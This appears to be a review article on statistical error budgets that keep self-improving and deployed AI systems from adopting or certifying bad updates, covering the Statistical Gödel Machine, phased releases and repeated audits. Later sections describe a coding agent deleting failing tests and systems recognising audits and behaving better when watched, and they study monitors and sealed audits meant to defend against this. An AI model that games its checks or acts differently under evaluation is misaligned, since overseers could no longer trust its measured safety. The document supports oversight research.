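Some AI systems propose changes to their own prompts, code or training, test them, and keep the ones that score well. As with medical software, the number of updates is unknown, so developers can't divide an error budget equally among the tests. Feng and colleagues' moving window refills the budget over time, so the chance of at least one bad update keeps growing. A lifetime error budget never refills, which limits the chance that the system will ever adopt a bad change, even if the system runs forever.

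The strictest version of this idea is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets one error budget for the whole series of tests.

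### How the Statistical Gödel Machine decides

Each proposed change goes through five steps:

1. **Propose.** The system suggests changes and may screen them on development data, which it can use as often as it likes.
2. **Freeze.** It picks one candidate and fixes the candidate, the current version, the score and the test.
3. **Reserve.** It gives the test a number, k, and sets aside a share of the error budget, α_k, before seeing any results.
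4. **Test.** It compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data.
5. **Adopt or keep.** It adopts the candidate if the evidence is strong enough for a test at level α_k. Otherwise it keeps the current version.

Failed and interrupted tests still use up their share of the error budget. Restarting the system must not reset the test count, because a system that could go back to test 1 would have an unlimited budget.

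The candidate can be a finished model or a training method, and the data needed depends on which it is. A test on new images can show that one trained model is better than another. To show that a training method is better, the system would have to run it several times and compare the results.

### Why the total error stays within 5%

The shares must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to no more than the budget. Statisticians call such a schedule summable. For a budget of 5%, Wu and colleagues use

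α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

| Test | Share of the budget | Total used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% |

The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The fraction 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). When we add up the first K shares, everything cancels except the two ends, which leaves 0.05 × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. This never exceeds 5%.
2. Suppose that the candidate in test k is no better than the current version. Because the test uses fresh data, the chance of adopting the candidate is at most α_k, whatever happened in earlier tests. If the candidate is better, adopting it is not a mistake. Either way, the chance of a wrong adoption at test k is at most α_k.
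3. By the union bound, the chance of at least one wrong adoption over the system's lifetime is at most the sum of the shares, which is 5%.

The tests don't have to be independent, so the system can use everything it learned from earlier tests to design the next candidate. With probability at least 95%, every change it adopts is a real improvement, and its performance never falls as long as the definition of the score stays the same. This also rules out bio-creep, because a candidate has to be better than the current version. The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, though, since a system that rejected every change would also satisfy it.

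### Testing as a bet

A clinical trial that uses an error-spending function needs a planned end. The Statistical Gödel Machine can instead use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error guarantee no matter how often the data are checked or when testing stops.

The test works like a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and, on each test question, stakes half of their money on the candidate doing better than the current version. The money grows by half if only the candidate answers correctly, shrinks by half if only the current version does, and otherwise stays the same.

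If the candidate is no better, the game is at best fair, so gamblers who played it would end with at most £1 each on average, whatever rule they used for stopping. If they all stopped on reaching £40, and more than one in 40 got that far, the average would be above £1. The chance of reaching £40 with such a candidate is therefore at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the share for test 1.

In general, the system adopts a candidate when the winnings reach 1/α_k. Test 2 requires £120 and test 10 requires £2,200. A gambler who won every bet would need 10 wins in test 1, 12 in test 2 and 19 in test 10. The number of wins needed grows much more slowly than the share shrinks, because each win multiplies the gambler's money.

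Betting tests can miss improvements that a better test would find. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their tests would detect a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons. At the 5% level, one betting test would detect this candidate 28.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best possible test for that case.

### Experiments with and without a lifetime budget

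In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used a program that estimates integrals by dividing an interval into pieces. The program could change the number of pieces, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved within a set tolerance. For each of two tolerances, they ran 2,000 simulated lifetimes of 40 rounds. They could calculate the true effect of every change because the program had only seven possible settings.

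| Policy | Lifetimes with a wrong adoption (loose tolerance) | Final score (loose) | Comparisons (loose) | Final score (tight) | Comparisons (tight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 | 60.96% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 | 60.96% | 859 |
| Screen, then the lifetime budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 | 33.33% | 0 |

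A separate implementation of the same spending rule exactly matched the results in the third row. With the tight tolerance, no policy made a wrong adoption. The experiment shows that a quick screen can be unreliable, but it gives no reason to prefer a lifetime budget to an ordinary 5% test, which also made no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons.

A second set of simulations included many changes with no effect. In the version below, 30% of candidate changes had no effect, 25% were harmful and the rest were useful. "Large" and "small" gains refer to the size of the best available improvements.

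| | 5% test each time | Lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetimes with a wrong adoption, large gains | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Useful changes adopted, large gains | 5.36 | 5.03 |
| Lifetimes with a wrong adoption, small gains | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Useful changes adopted, small gains | 1.30 | 0.32 |

The lifetime budget prevented most of the mistakes, but nearly all of them were changes that had no effect. Under the 5% test, at most one lifetime in 2,000 included a harmful change. When gains were small, the lifetime budget also made the system miss about three quarters of its useful changes.

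These results probably make the 5% test look safer than it is. About 12 candidates in each lifetime had no effect. The quick screen removed more than two thirds of them, and the betting test seems to have wrongly passed only about 1% of the rest. A more efficient test that used its full 5% allowance would have wrongly passed a candidate in about 17% of lifetimes, and that share would rise with the number of rounds.

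Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure once on a real image classifier, though this run included only two tests, far too few to check a lifetime error rate. In the first test, the candidate was right on 3,941 images that the current version got wrong, and the reverse was true of 954, so the system adopted the candidate. It then trained a new candidate from the adopted model. In the second test the counts were 401 and 405, and the system kept the current version. Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training.

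### Robot controllers: passing on an unused share

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents a variant for controllers that learn in simulation and then run a real machine. Its method, Dejavu, tests a candidate controller before it runs the machine, using recordings of the current controller. It gives more weight to recordings in which the current controller acted as the candidate would have. If a betting test shows that the candidate's expected cost is below a fixed safety limit, Dejavu replaces the current controller with the candidate.

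The budget uses the same schedule as Wu and colleagues' but reuses some of the shares. A test's share goes to the next test only if the test approves its candidate. This is safe because a test that approves a safe controller has made no mistake, so its share is still unused. If it approves an unsafe controller, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later mistakes can't raise the probability of making at least one.

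Dejavu also holds back part of each new share in case it needs several attempts to find a controller that passes. With the 7.5% budget that Tangri and Calliess used, the first four tests would have these levels:

| Test | Ordinary schedule | Dejavu, if every earlier test passed | Dejavu, if every earlier test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 2.71% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 3.18% | 0.31% |
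| 4 | 0.38% | 3.48% | 0.16% |

After a long run of successes, the level approaches 4.8% instead of zero. Alpha-investing also adds to the error budget after a success, but it controls only the expected share of mistakes. Dejavu returns no more of the budget than the test used, so it can still limit the chance of ever making a mistake. The total limit was 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the original controller was unsafe.

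Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on three benchmarks, with 20 runs each. Dejavu stayed within its limit on all three and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. The remaining method earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. The "real" environments were simulations, and the guarantee assumes that the machine and its surroundings don't change.

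### AI data analysts: testing on cases with a known answer

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed a lifetime error budget for AI agents that analyse data, such as the results of a drug study. Their method tests every new version of the agent on freshly simulated datasets with no effect to find, so any positive finding is an error. The developer can simulate as many datasets as the test needs.

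The developer aims to keep the agent's false positive rate at or below 5% in every study, and approves a version only if the data show that its rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The remaining margin covers a 0.5% chance of ever approving a version whose rate exceeds 4.52% in some scenario. Update r gets a share of that 0.5% proportional to 1/r², so the shares are about 0.24% for the first update, 0.06% for the second and 0.002% for the tenth.

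Sun and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten updates in each of 20 runs. One agent judged whether two drug products were equivalent, and another decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Without checks, false positive rates reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With the lifetime budget, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power they could have gained from valid updates.

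In one run, the model proposed checking the results of an app experiment every day, which raised the false positive rate to 17%. This is the same mistake as unadjusted interim looks in a clinical trial. After the developer's test rejected the update, the model proposed a stricter rule that was more or less a group sequential design. A feature could launch early only if its p-value was tiny, and otherwise had to meet a corrected threshold on day 14.

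The guarantee covers only the scenarios the developer simulates. When Sun and colleagues tested approved versions of the drug-study agent in 690 other scenarios, the rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of them, though it was never above 5.8%.

### Reusing the same benchmark

Many self-improving systems test each change on a fixed benchmark, which can't supply fresh data. Each result influences the next candidate, so the system gradually adapts to the benchmark's questions, and the proof above then fails at its second step. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE that avoids this problem. The system learns only which candidate passed, if any, and not the scores. Its next candidates can then depend on the benchmark only through the list of past decisions, so REUSE divides the error budget among every list that could have occurred.

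The number of possible lists grows very quickly. With a 5% budget and eight candidates per round, each candidate gets 0.16% in the first round and about 0.0000002% in the tenth, if there have been two earlier promotions. Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two versions get different results on 10% of them. The smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about 1.2 percentage points in the first round, 2.0 points in the tenth, and 4.0 points in the 200th if there have been ten promotions.

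In experiments with 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods adopted were not real improvements, compared with none for REUSE. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. It gave up little performance partly because the largest gains in such a search tend to come early, when the test is still sensitive.

### Scrivens's limit on useful changes

A budget that prevents nearly all mistakes may also prevent nearly all progress. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe changes a gate can accept if its total error has a fixed limit. The gate accepts or rejects each change based on a score. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for unsafe changes and Δ for safe ones. The larger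 Δ is, which Scrivens calls the separation, the easier it is to tell safe changes from unsafe ones.

The limit takes three steps to derive:

1. Suppose the gate may accept an unsafe change with probability δ. The best rule is to accept every score above a threshold, by a standard result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A safe change then passes with probability TPR(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where TPR stands for true positive rate, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
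2. The gate makes N decisions, and its values of δ must add up to the budget B. Each extra bit of error allowance increases TPR by less than the one before, so the gate accepts the most safe changes if it gives every decision the same allowance, B/N.
3. The greatest number of safe changes it can expect to accept, even if all N changes are safe, is therefore

U* = N · TPR(B/N)

For a million changes, Scrivens sets B at 1, so each decision has an error allowance of one in a million. The threshold is then a score of 4.75. With a separation of 1, a safe change has to score 3.75 standard deviations above its average to pass, so the gate would accept only about 87 of a million safe changes. A budget of 1 is also very loose, since if all million changes were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

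An AI lab might make 20 decisions with a 5% budget, which allows 0.25% for each:

| Separation | Chance that a safe change passes | Safe changes accepted out of 20, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 58% | 11.5 |

Scrivens suggests that the limit may not matter for up to about 100 decisions if the budget is generous. But a 5% budget is not generous, and at a separation of 1 the lab would probably accept nothing.

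The real separation can be much smaller. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports values between 0.059 and 0.091 for small neural networks controlling three simulated robots. In another simulation, where a robot had to avoid obstacles, none of the 18 gates combined limited error with continued progress. One that Scrivens retrained every 50 steps accepted nothing after step 42 of 500.

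Scrivens's alternative is to prove that a change is safe instead of estimating whether it is. If a network is safe by a known margin, and there is a proven limit on how fast its behaviour changes with its parameters, every network within a certain distance of it is also safe. Accepting a change to any of these networks uses none of the error budget. This worked for networks with up to 17,408 parameters. For language models, Scrivens had to estimate the limit instead of proving it, and in one test "safe" meant only that the model had not become much worse at predicting text. Neither test comes close to proving that a frontier model is safe.

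### Reconciling the two results

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine seems to allow unlimited safe improvement under a 5% error budget, while Scrivens finds that a gate with a limited budget accepts almost nothing. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because Scrivens fixes the amount of evidence per decision, whereas Wu and colleagues let the tests grow.

If a gate averages n independent measurements of each change, the separation grows in proportion to the square root of n. In the 20-decision example, averaging 17 measurements raises the separation from 1 to about 4.1, and the gate can accept about 18 safe changes instead of 0.7. For a million decisions, averaging 37 measurements of each would raise the number accepted from 87 to more than 900,000. That is only about twice as many measurements per decision as in the lab's case, even though the allowance per decision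 is 2,500 times smaller.

This happens because the evidence needed grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α_k. Wu and colleagues show that one simple test will detect an improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β if the number of comparisons is more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

For an improvement of ten percentage points and a 90% chance of detecting it, this gives:

| Test | Comparisons |
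|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,900 |

Tangri and Calliess and the work on AI data analysts find the same logarithmic growth. A lifetime budget is therefore practical if a lab can collect more evidence for later tests. If it can't, the chance of detecting a better candidate falls, as Scrivens predicts and Wu and colleagues' own figures show. With at most 512 comparisons, their betting test would have a 23.6% chance of detecting the candidate that wins 55% of comparisons in test 1, 4.6% in test 10 and 1.0% in test 40. Even the best possible test would have only a 4.0% chance by test 40. Wu and colleagues also prove that a system with this kind of schedule will eventually stop accepting changes if no single test can produce evidence above a fixed strength.

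The amount of data needed usually depends more on the size of the improvements than on the number of tests. Halving the improvement quadruples the data needed, while going from test 1 to test 1,000 less than triples it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, find a related ceiling for agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Their basic rule allows limited changes on tasks the agent already does well, and counts the whole allowance as a possible loss. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, the rule allows a three-point change on the other tasks, and measurement error takes up two points. The rule can't approve further improvements once the agent's score reaches about 95.3%. A stricter check of each candidate's actual losses can raise this ceiling.

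More testing also helps only if the overlap between the test results of safe and unsafe changes comes from noise. If two models behave identically in every test but one has a hidden flaw, averaging more results won't separate them. Scrivens's limit then applies however much data the lab collects, and the lab needs a different kind of test, such as one that examines the model's internal workings.

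### A changing objective

All of these guarantees assume that the score keeps the same meaning. Wu and colleagues point out that if the tasks or the scoring rule change, an old result no longer shows that the current version is better than earlier ones. Starting a new budget for each period does not fix this, and the lifetime limit no longer holds. Scrivens's main theorem likewise assumes that safe and unsafe changes keep the same score distributions.

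Cai and colleagues allow for gradual change in the tasks by subtracting it from the guaranteed gains. If ten updates each guarantee an improvement of one percentage point, but 15% of the tasks are replaced over the same period, the agent could end up worse than it started. This is a serious limitation for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

### A corrupted evaluator

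Wu and colleagues put the scoring code, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that the system can't modify. Without that protection, a coding agent could raise its score by deleting the tests it fails. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, considers agents that produce their own training data and help build the evaluator. The standard guarantees no longer apply to such agents, although they may still improve. Sengupta's design includes a gate based on Wu and colleagues' work, but Sengupta left it out of the live experiments because it took too long to run.

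A model can also undermine a test without changing any code. The guarantee for AI data analysts assumes that the agent can't tell simulated studies from real ones, but the more capable models that Hastings-Woodhouse had in mind may be able to. Scrivens's calculation avoids the issue by assuming that there is a perfect but resource-intensive method for deciding which changes are safe.

### Harm that the score does not measure

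A system can improve its score while becoming more dangerous in some other way. Sun and colleagues tested this with their data analysts by approving any update that reliably increased the chance of detecting a real effect. An analyst can meet that standard by reporting more effects of every kind, including false ones. Under this rule, they approved versions with false positive rates above 5% in every run of the drug study and in 95% of runs for the shopping app, where the false positive rate reached 81.7%.

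An average can also hide the harm. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) studies monitoring rules that an AI system revises, such as a rule for how quickly hospital staff should respond to an alarm. Suppose that 5% of alarms are critical, and that a revised rule works for 99% of ordinary alarms but only 20% of critical ones. The rule would still pass a test that required 90% success, because its overall success rate is 95%. Wu and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap, since it covers average performance and does not limit catastrophic losses. Dejavu limits a controller's average cost, so a controller that occasionally causes a disaster could pass if its cost is usually very low.

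Lanotte's solution is to test the critical cases separately, under the same lifetime budget, and to require a revision to pass both tests. This takes more data. If 5% of alarms are critical, the hospital has to observe about 20 alarms to get one critical one. Someone also has to decide in advance which cases are critical, and the method can't protect cases that nobody thought to name.

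## Deployed systems: widening access in stages and certifying again after withdrawal

Tests before release can't reveal every harm, so companies often give a new version to a small share of users first and monitor the results. A harm budget can determine how fast that share grows. If the system starts to fail, the company withdraws, repairs and recertifies it. Each recertification is another chance to approve an unacceptable system, so a deployed system may need both a harm budget while it runs and an error budget for each recertification.

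### A loss budget for one release

In a phased release, some randomly chosen users get the new version at each stage and the rest keep the old one. Li, Mao and Bojinov's *Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculates how many users should get the new version at each stage.

The company chooses a loss budget, B, and a tolerance, δ, for the probability of exceeding it. The loss compares each user's outcome under the new version, such as the revenue they bring in, with what it would have been under the old one. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so the company estimates the missing one from users who kept the old version.

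Each stage t gets a share of the tolerance, Δₜ. Over T stages, the shares must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

A release that is within budget at the start of stage t has at least a 1 − Δₜ chance of staying within budget through that stage. Multiplying these chances gives a lower bound on the chance of staying within budget through every stage. With ten equal stages and a 5% overall tolerance, each Δₜ is 0.51%.

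A single stage then has three steps:

1. The company estimates the average outcome under each version from the data so far, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. For each possible number of users, it calculates the expected total loss and its standard deviation.
3. It picks the largest number for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most 0.51%, up to half of the users. If losses follow a normal distribution, the budget must exceed the expected loss by at least 2.57 standard deviations.

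In one setting that Li and colleagues simulated, a company has 500 new users at each stage and a loss budget of 500 points. At the start, the company knows almost nothing, so it gives each version's average a standard deviation of 10 points. For 13 users, the total loss has a standard deviation of 185 points, and 2.57 times that is 474, which is within the budget. For 14 users the figure would be 510, so the company gives the new version to 13 people.

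The size of the second stage depends on how those 13 users fare compared with the other 487:

| Average result for the 13 users | Users given the new version at stage 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 250 (the maximum) |
| 1 point worse | About 140 |
| 3 points worse | About 80 |

Even when the new version looks worse, the company gives it to more people than before, because most of the budget is left. The algorithm is designed to release the version as fast as the budget allows. A company that wanted to stop a harmful release early would need a separate rule.

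Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated releases in each of five settings, with a tolerance of 5%. In four settings, the difference between the versions stayed constant while the pattern of outcomes varied, and between 1.2% and 1.5% of releases exceeded the budget. In the fifth, the new version got one point worse at every stage, and 18.3% of releases exceeded the budget. The algorithm predicts each stage from earlier ones, so it keeps underestimating a harm that grows. The harm from an AI model could grow this way if people gradually learned to misuse it.

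In simulations where a new version started two points worse and improved over time, reserving part of the budget for later stages made the overall release faster, because more budget was left once the version had become good.

Li and colleagues also compared their schedules with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual data were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set a risk budget, but their schedule roughly matched one of theirs with a loss budget of 1,500, most of it held back at first, and a tolerance of 1%. The method might therefore help estimate how much risk a company has been implicitly accepting.

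### Late losses and rare disasters

The method works when no single loss is large compared with the budget, the company can measure losses before it chooses the next stage, and one user's version doesn't affect anyone else. These conditions usually hold for revenue losses, but none of them holds for catastrophes.

Suppose that a new version looks one point better for almost everyone, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per user of causing a loss of a million points. This loss would probably not occur in the first stage, so the algorithm would move to 250 users per stage. Over ten stages, 2,263 people would get the new version, and the chance of at least one such loss would be about 20%, four times the tolerance. A single loss would be 2,000 times the budget.

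*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) covers experiments in which people join at different times and the new version can change both when an outcome occurs and how large it is. In one example, a customer would spend 1.20 at about time 19 with the old version, or 0.69 at about time 1 with the new one. The new version therefore looks 0.69 better at time 10 but 0.51 worse at time 20.

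Their method is anytime-valid, but it assumes that each outcome has a maximum size. It also measures only what has happened so far, so it would record no harm from a biological weapon still in development. Lindon and Kallus say that companies will often need to keep monitoring until every user has been in the experiment for a set period.

Makers of self-driving cars approach rare, severe harm differently, by deploying cars while still building confidence in them. They do this because proving an acceptable accident rate in advance would take more accident-free driving than companies are commonly thought able to afford, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method, by Bishop and colleagues, that makes each expansion depend on a cautious estimate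 of the chance that the cars will operate for a stated future period without a failure.

For example, suppose a developer is 90% confident before launch that a car has no dangerous fault, and the car then completes 1,000 trips safely. The developer doesn't know how often a fault would cause a failure, so it assumes whichever rate makes the future risk highest. The chance of a failure is then at most 0.4% over the next 100 trips and 2.6% over the next 1,000. A stage with a risk limit of 0.5% could include the 100 trips but not the 1,000. If the developer had started with only 50% confidence, even the 100 trips would carry a risk of up to 2.6%. The initial confidence has to come from evidence other than the trips, such as the car's design, and an AI lab may have little basis for estimating its own.

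### When to go back to the old version

Companies usually decide whether to continue a phased release by comparing its users with a control group. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes automated health checks that do this before each phase. Meta also records how many of each check's alarms are real and how many real problems it catches.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), also from Meta, criticises the common practice of treating a launch as safe if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. Suppose two launches each have an estimated effect of −0.5 points per user, with standard errors of 1 and 5. Both pass, but if we average the possible losses and count possible gains as zero, the expected harm is about 0.7 points for the precise estimate and 2.3 for the noisy one. The paper recommends judging launches by expected harm, which a company could subtract from a budget.

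*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria before deployment and matching the size and length of the trial to what the update could damage. An update that gives an agent access to sensitive data would need a stricter trial than one that changes wording. The paper also warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval, the mistake that error-spending functions and anytime-valid tests correct.

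These methods are harder to apply when conditions change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a company retrains a model because its users or data have changed, the same change can corrupt both the new version and the comparison used to judge it. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested anytime-valid monitors on real streams of forecasts. One type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, and automatic responses to another monitor's alarms did more damage than the monitoring prevented. Before a lab starts withdrawing models whenever an alarm sounds, it should measure how often alarms sound when nothing is wrong.

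### Certifying a system again and again

A system that a company withdraws and brings back many times needs repeated certification. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certificates that each cover one fixed configuration of an AI system, doing a stated mix of tasks, until an expiry date. A certificate ends early if the company changes the configuration or monitoring raises an alarm. A fallback, such as human staff, then does the work until the system passes a new audit. All of the paper's numerical results come from simulations rather than real AI systems.

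In one simulation, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. The monitor detected the jump in every run, after an average of 55 tasks, and switching to the fallback cut failures from 220 to 41. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks, so small declines can go undetected for a long time.

Withdrawal also has a cost. If the system fails 20% of the time and the fallback 1%, each task moved to the fallback prevents 0.19 failures on average, so withdrawal is worthwhile only if the fallback's extra cost per task is less than the harm of 0.19 failures. A regulator that counted only incidents would favour withdrawal no matter how expensive the fallback was.

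deVadoss compares three ways to set the error rate for each new certification:

- **Halving.** The company allows 2.5% for the first certification, 1.25% for the next, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%.
- **Resetting.** Every certification gets a fresh 5%.
- **Alpha-investing.** Each test costs some of the allowance and each success earns some back.

In the simulation, a deployment returned for certification 24 times. Each time, it had a 70% chance of being good, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its failure rate was exactly 5%, the lowest rate that counted as unacceptable. Each audit used 400 tasks. These were the results over 5,000 runs:

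| Rule | Good deployments certified | Runs with at least one false certification | False certifications per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Resetting | 94% | 23% | 0.27 |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 0.46 |

deVadoss added this version of the simulation after the first run. In the original, unacceptable deployments failed 8% of the time, and an audit of 400 tasks almost never passed one under any rule. The high error rates in the table therefore involve deployments that were only just unacceptable.

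Halving rejects so many good deployments because the standard soon becomes almost impossible to meet:

| Certification | Error rate allowed | Failures allowed in 400 tasks | Chance that a good deployment passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 7 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 1 | 0.3% |

From the 26th certification, even a system with no failures in 400 tasks could not pass.

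Halving is an unusually harsh way to divide a lifetime budget. The schedule that Wu and colleagues used for self-modifying systems also keeps the total within 5% but shrinks more slowly. In deVadoss's simulation, it would certify about 35% of good deployments instead of 21%. Larger audits would help more. With about 2,000 tasks instead of 400, a good deployment would still have a 90% chance of passing the 24th certification under halving.

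Resetting did better than alpha-investing in every column of the results table. But alpha-investing still limits the share of false certifications if most candidates are bad. If 95% of deployments were unacceptable instead of 30%, about 42% of the certificates issued under resetting would be wrong. Alpha-investing would keep the modified false discovery rate below 5%.

### Any mistake, or a small share of mistakes?

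Halving limits the family-wise error rate, while alpha-investing limits a form of the false discovery rate. deVadoss suggests that regulators may care more about the false discovery rate, the share of certified systems that are unacceptable, but leaves that policy judgement to them. Statistics can't settle the choice, because it depends on how much harm a wrong certification does compared with the good a correct one does.

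In the simulation, alpha-investing certified about 12 more good deployments per run than halving, and made about 0.44 more false certifications. It is therefore the better choice if a false certification does less than roughly 27 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may well be true of an agent that sorts customer complaints, since the company can apologise, pay compensation and withdraw the agent.

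If a false certification could lead to thousands of deaths, the harm would be far more than 27 times the benefit of one more useful deployment. There may also be no later certifications over which to average out the mistake. In that case, a regulator should limit the chance of any false certification and accept that some good systems will wait longer or need larger audits. The same company might reasonably use alpha-investing for its complaint-sorting agents and a family-wise limit for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

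Even under a family-wise limit, a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a catastrophic system is probably far too high, unless other safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely after release.

### One budget for the whole company

A separate budget for each deployment has the same loophole as a fixed allowance for each decision, because a company can split one deployment into many. If it split an unacceptable customer-service agent into ten regional versions, each with its own 5% error budget and an independent audit, the chance of at least one false certification could reach 40%.

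deVadoss's answer is a single error budget for the whole company. The regulator sets the total, and the company divides it among its deployments in advance. By the union bound, the chance of any false certification stays within the total however the company divides it.

This freedom lets a company put its budget where certification is most valuable. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) found a similar benefit with data from the online retailer ASOS. Under a fixed company-wide limit on privacy loss, allocating more of the budget to the experiments that had the most to gain from extra information produced more clicks.

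A company's most valuable deployment may also be its most dangerous. A deployment with a larger share of the error budget faces an easier test, so a company could give 4% to a profitable medical agent and divide the remaining 1% among harmless agents. The total would still be 5%, but the expected harm could rise. A regulator could prevent this by capping the share for any deployment that could cause severe harm.

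Zhang and colleagues prove that the company can also avoid dividing the budget if it fixes the order of its candidates in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. It can make a mistake only if the first unacceptable candidate in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The drawback is that one failure ends the series, even if every later candidate is acceptable.

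A company-wide budget also requires the regulator to know which deployments belong to which company. Otherwise, a company could use subsidiaries to reopen the same loophole. Even then, the budget doesn't limit the total risk across an industry.

### Systems that recognise the test

Every error budget so far assumes that a system fails as often in an audit as in real use. deVadoss calculates what happens if a system can sometimes recognise audit tasks and fails 60% less often on the ones it recognises. The audit has 400 tasks and should refuse certification to any system with a real failure rate of 5% or more. It is supposed to certify such a system by mistake at most 2.5% of the time.

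| Real failure rate | Never recognises the test | Recognises half of the tasks | Recognises every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | Below 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 12.2% |

The figures are the chances that an unacceptable system passes. A system that fails 6% of real tasks but recognises every audit task fails only 2.4% of the audit tasks, so it looks almost as good as one whose true failure rate is 2%.

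Dividing the error budget more strictly does little to fix this. If such a system goes through two certifications under halving, the company has allowed a total error of 3.75%, but the system has about a 91% chance of passing at least once. A larger audit would make it even more likely to pass, because the audit would measure the misleading 2.4% more precisely.

The auditor could lower the maximum failure rate from 5% to 2% to allow for the 60% reduction. But nobody would know the right correction for a real system, and a system that never failed a task it recognised would pass under any limit.

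deVadoss proposes to hide the audit inside real use:

1. Before the period begins, the auditor secretly chooses a random sample of the tasks that the system will receive. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the list, and the auditor can't change it later.
2. The system handles all its tasks as usual.
3. Afterwards, an independent person judges the sampled results, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can check it.

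The system can't behave differently on the sampled tasks because nothing distinguishes them from the others. In the simulation, a system with a real failure rate of 6% passed 0.2% of the time, however good it was at recognising ordinary tests.

Sampling real tasks also stops a company from describing its work as easier than it is. In another of deVadoss's simulations, companies could declare the mix of tasks for their own audit. Among systems that should have failed, the average chance of certification rose from 0.2% with an honest description to 46% with the most favourable one.

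The regulator could also use the same sample to judge evaluators, by comparing the failure rates they predicted with the sealed results and penalising large errors. For the system in the example, an evaluator would do best to predict 2.4% if it were judged against recognisable tests, and 6% if it were judged against real use.

Sealed audits also have drawbacks. Someone must be able to tell afterwards whether a task went wrong, without alerting the system while it works. If the company controls those judgements, it can hide failures. The system must also be in use before the audit can finish. If it handles 10,000 tasks in that time and fails 8% of them, about 800 failures occur before anyone decides whether to certify it. A company could limit this harm by running the sealed audit during an early stage of a phased release.

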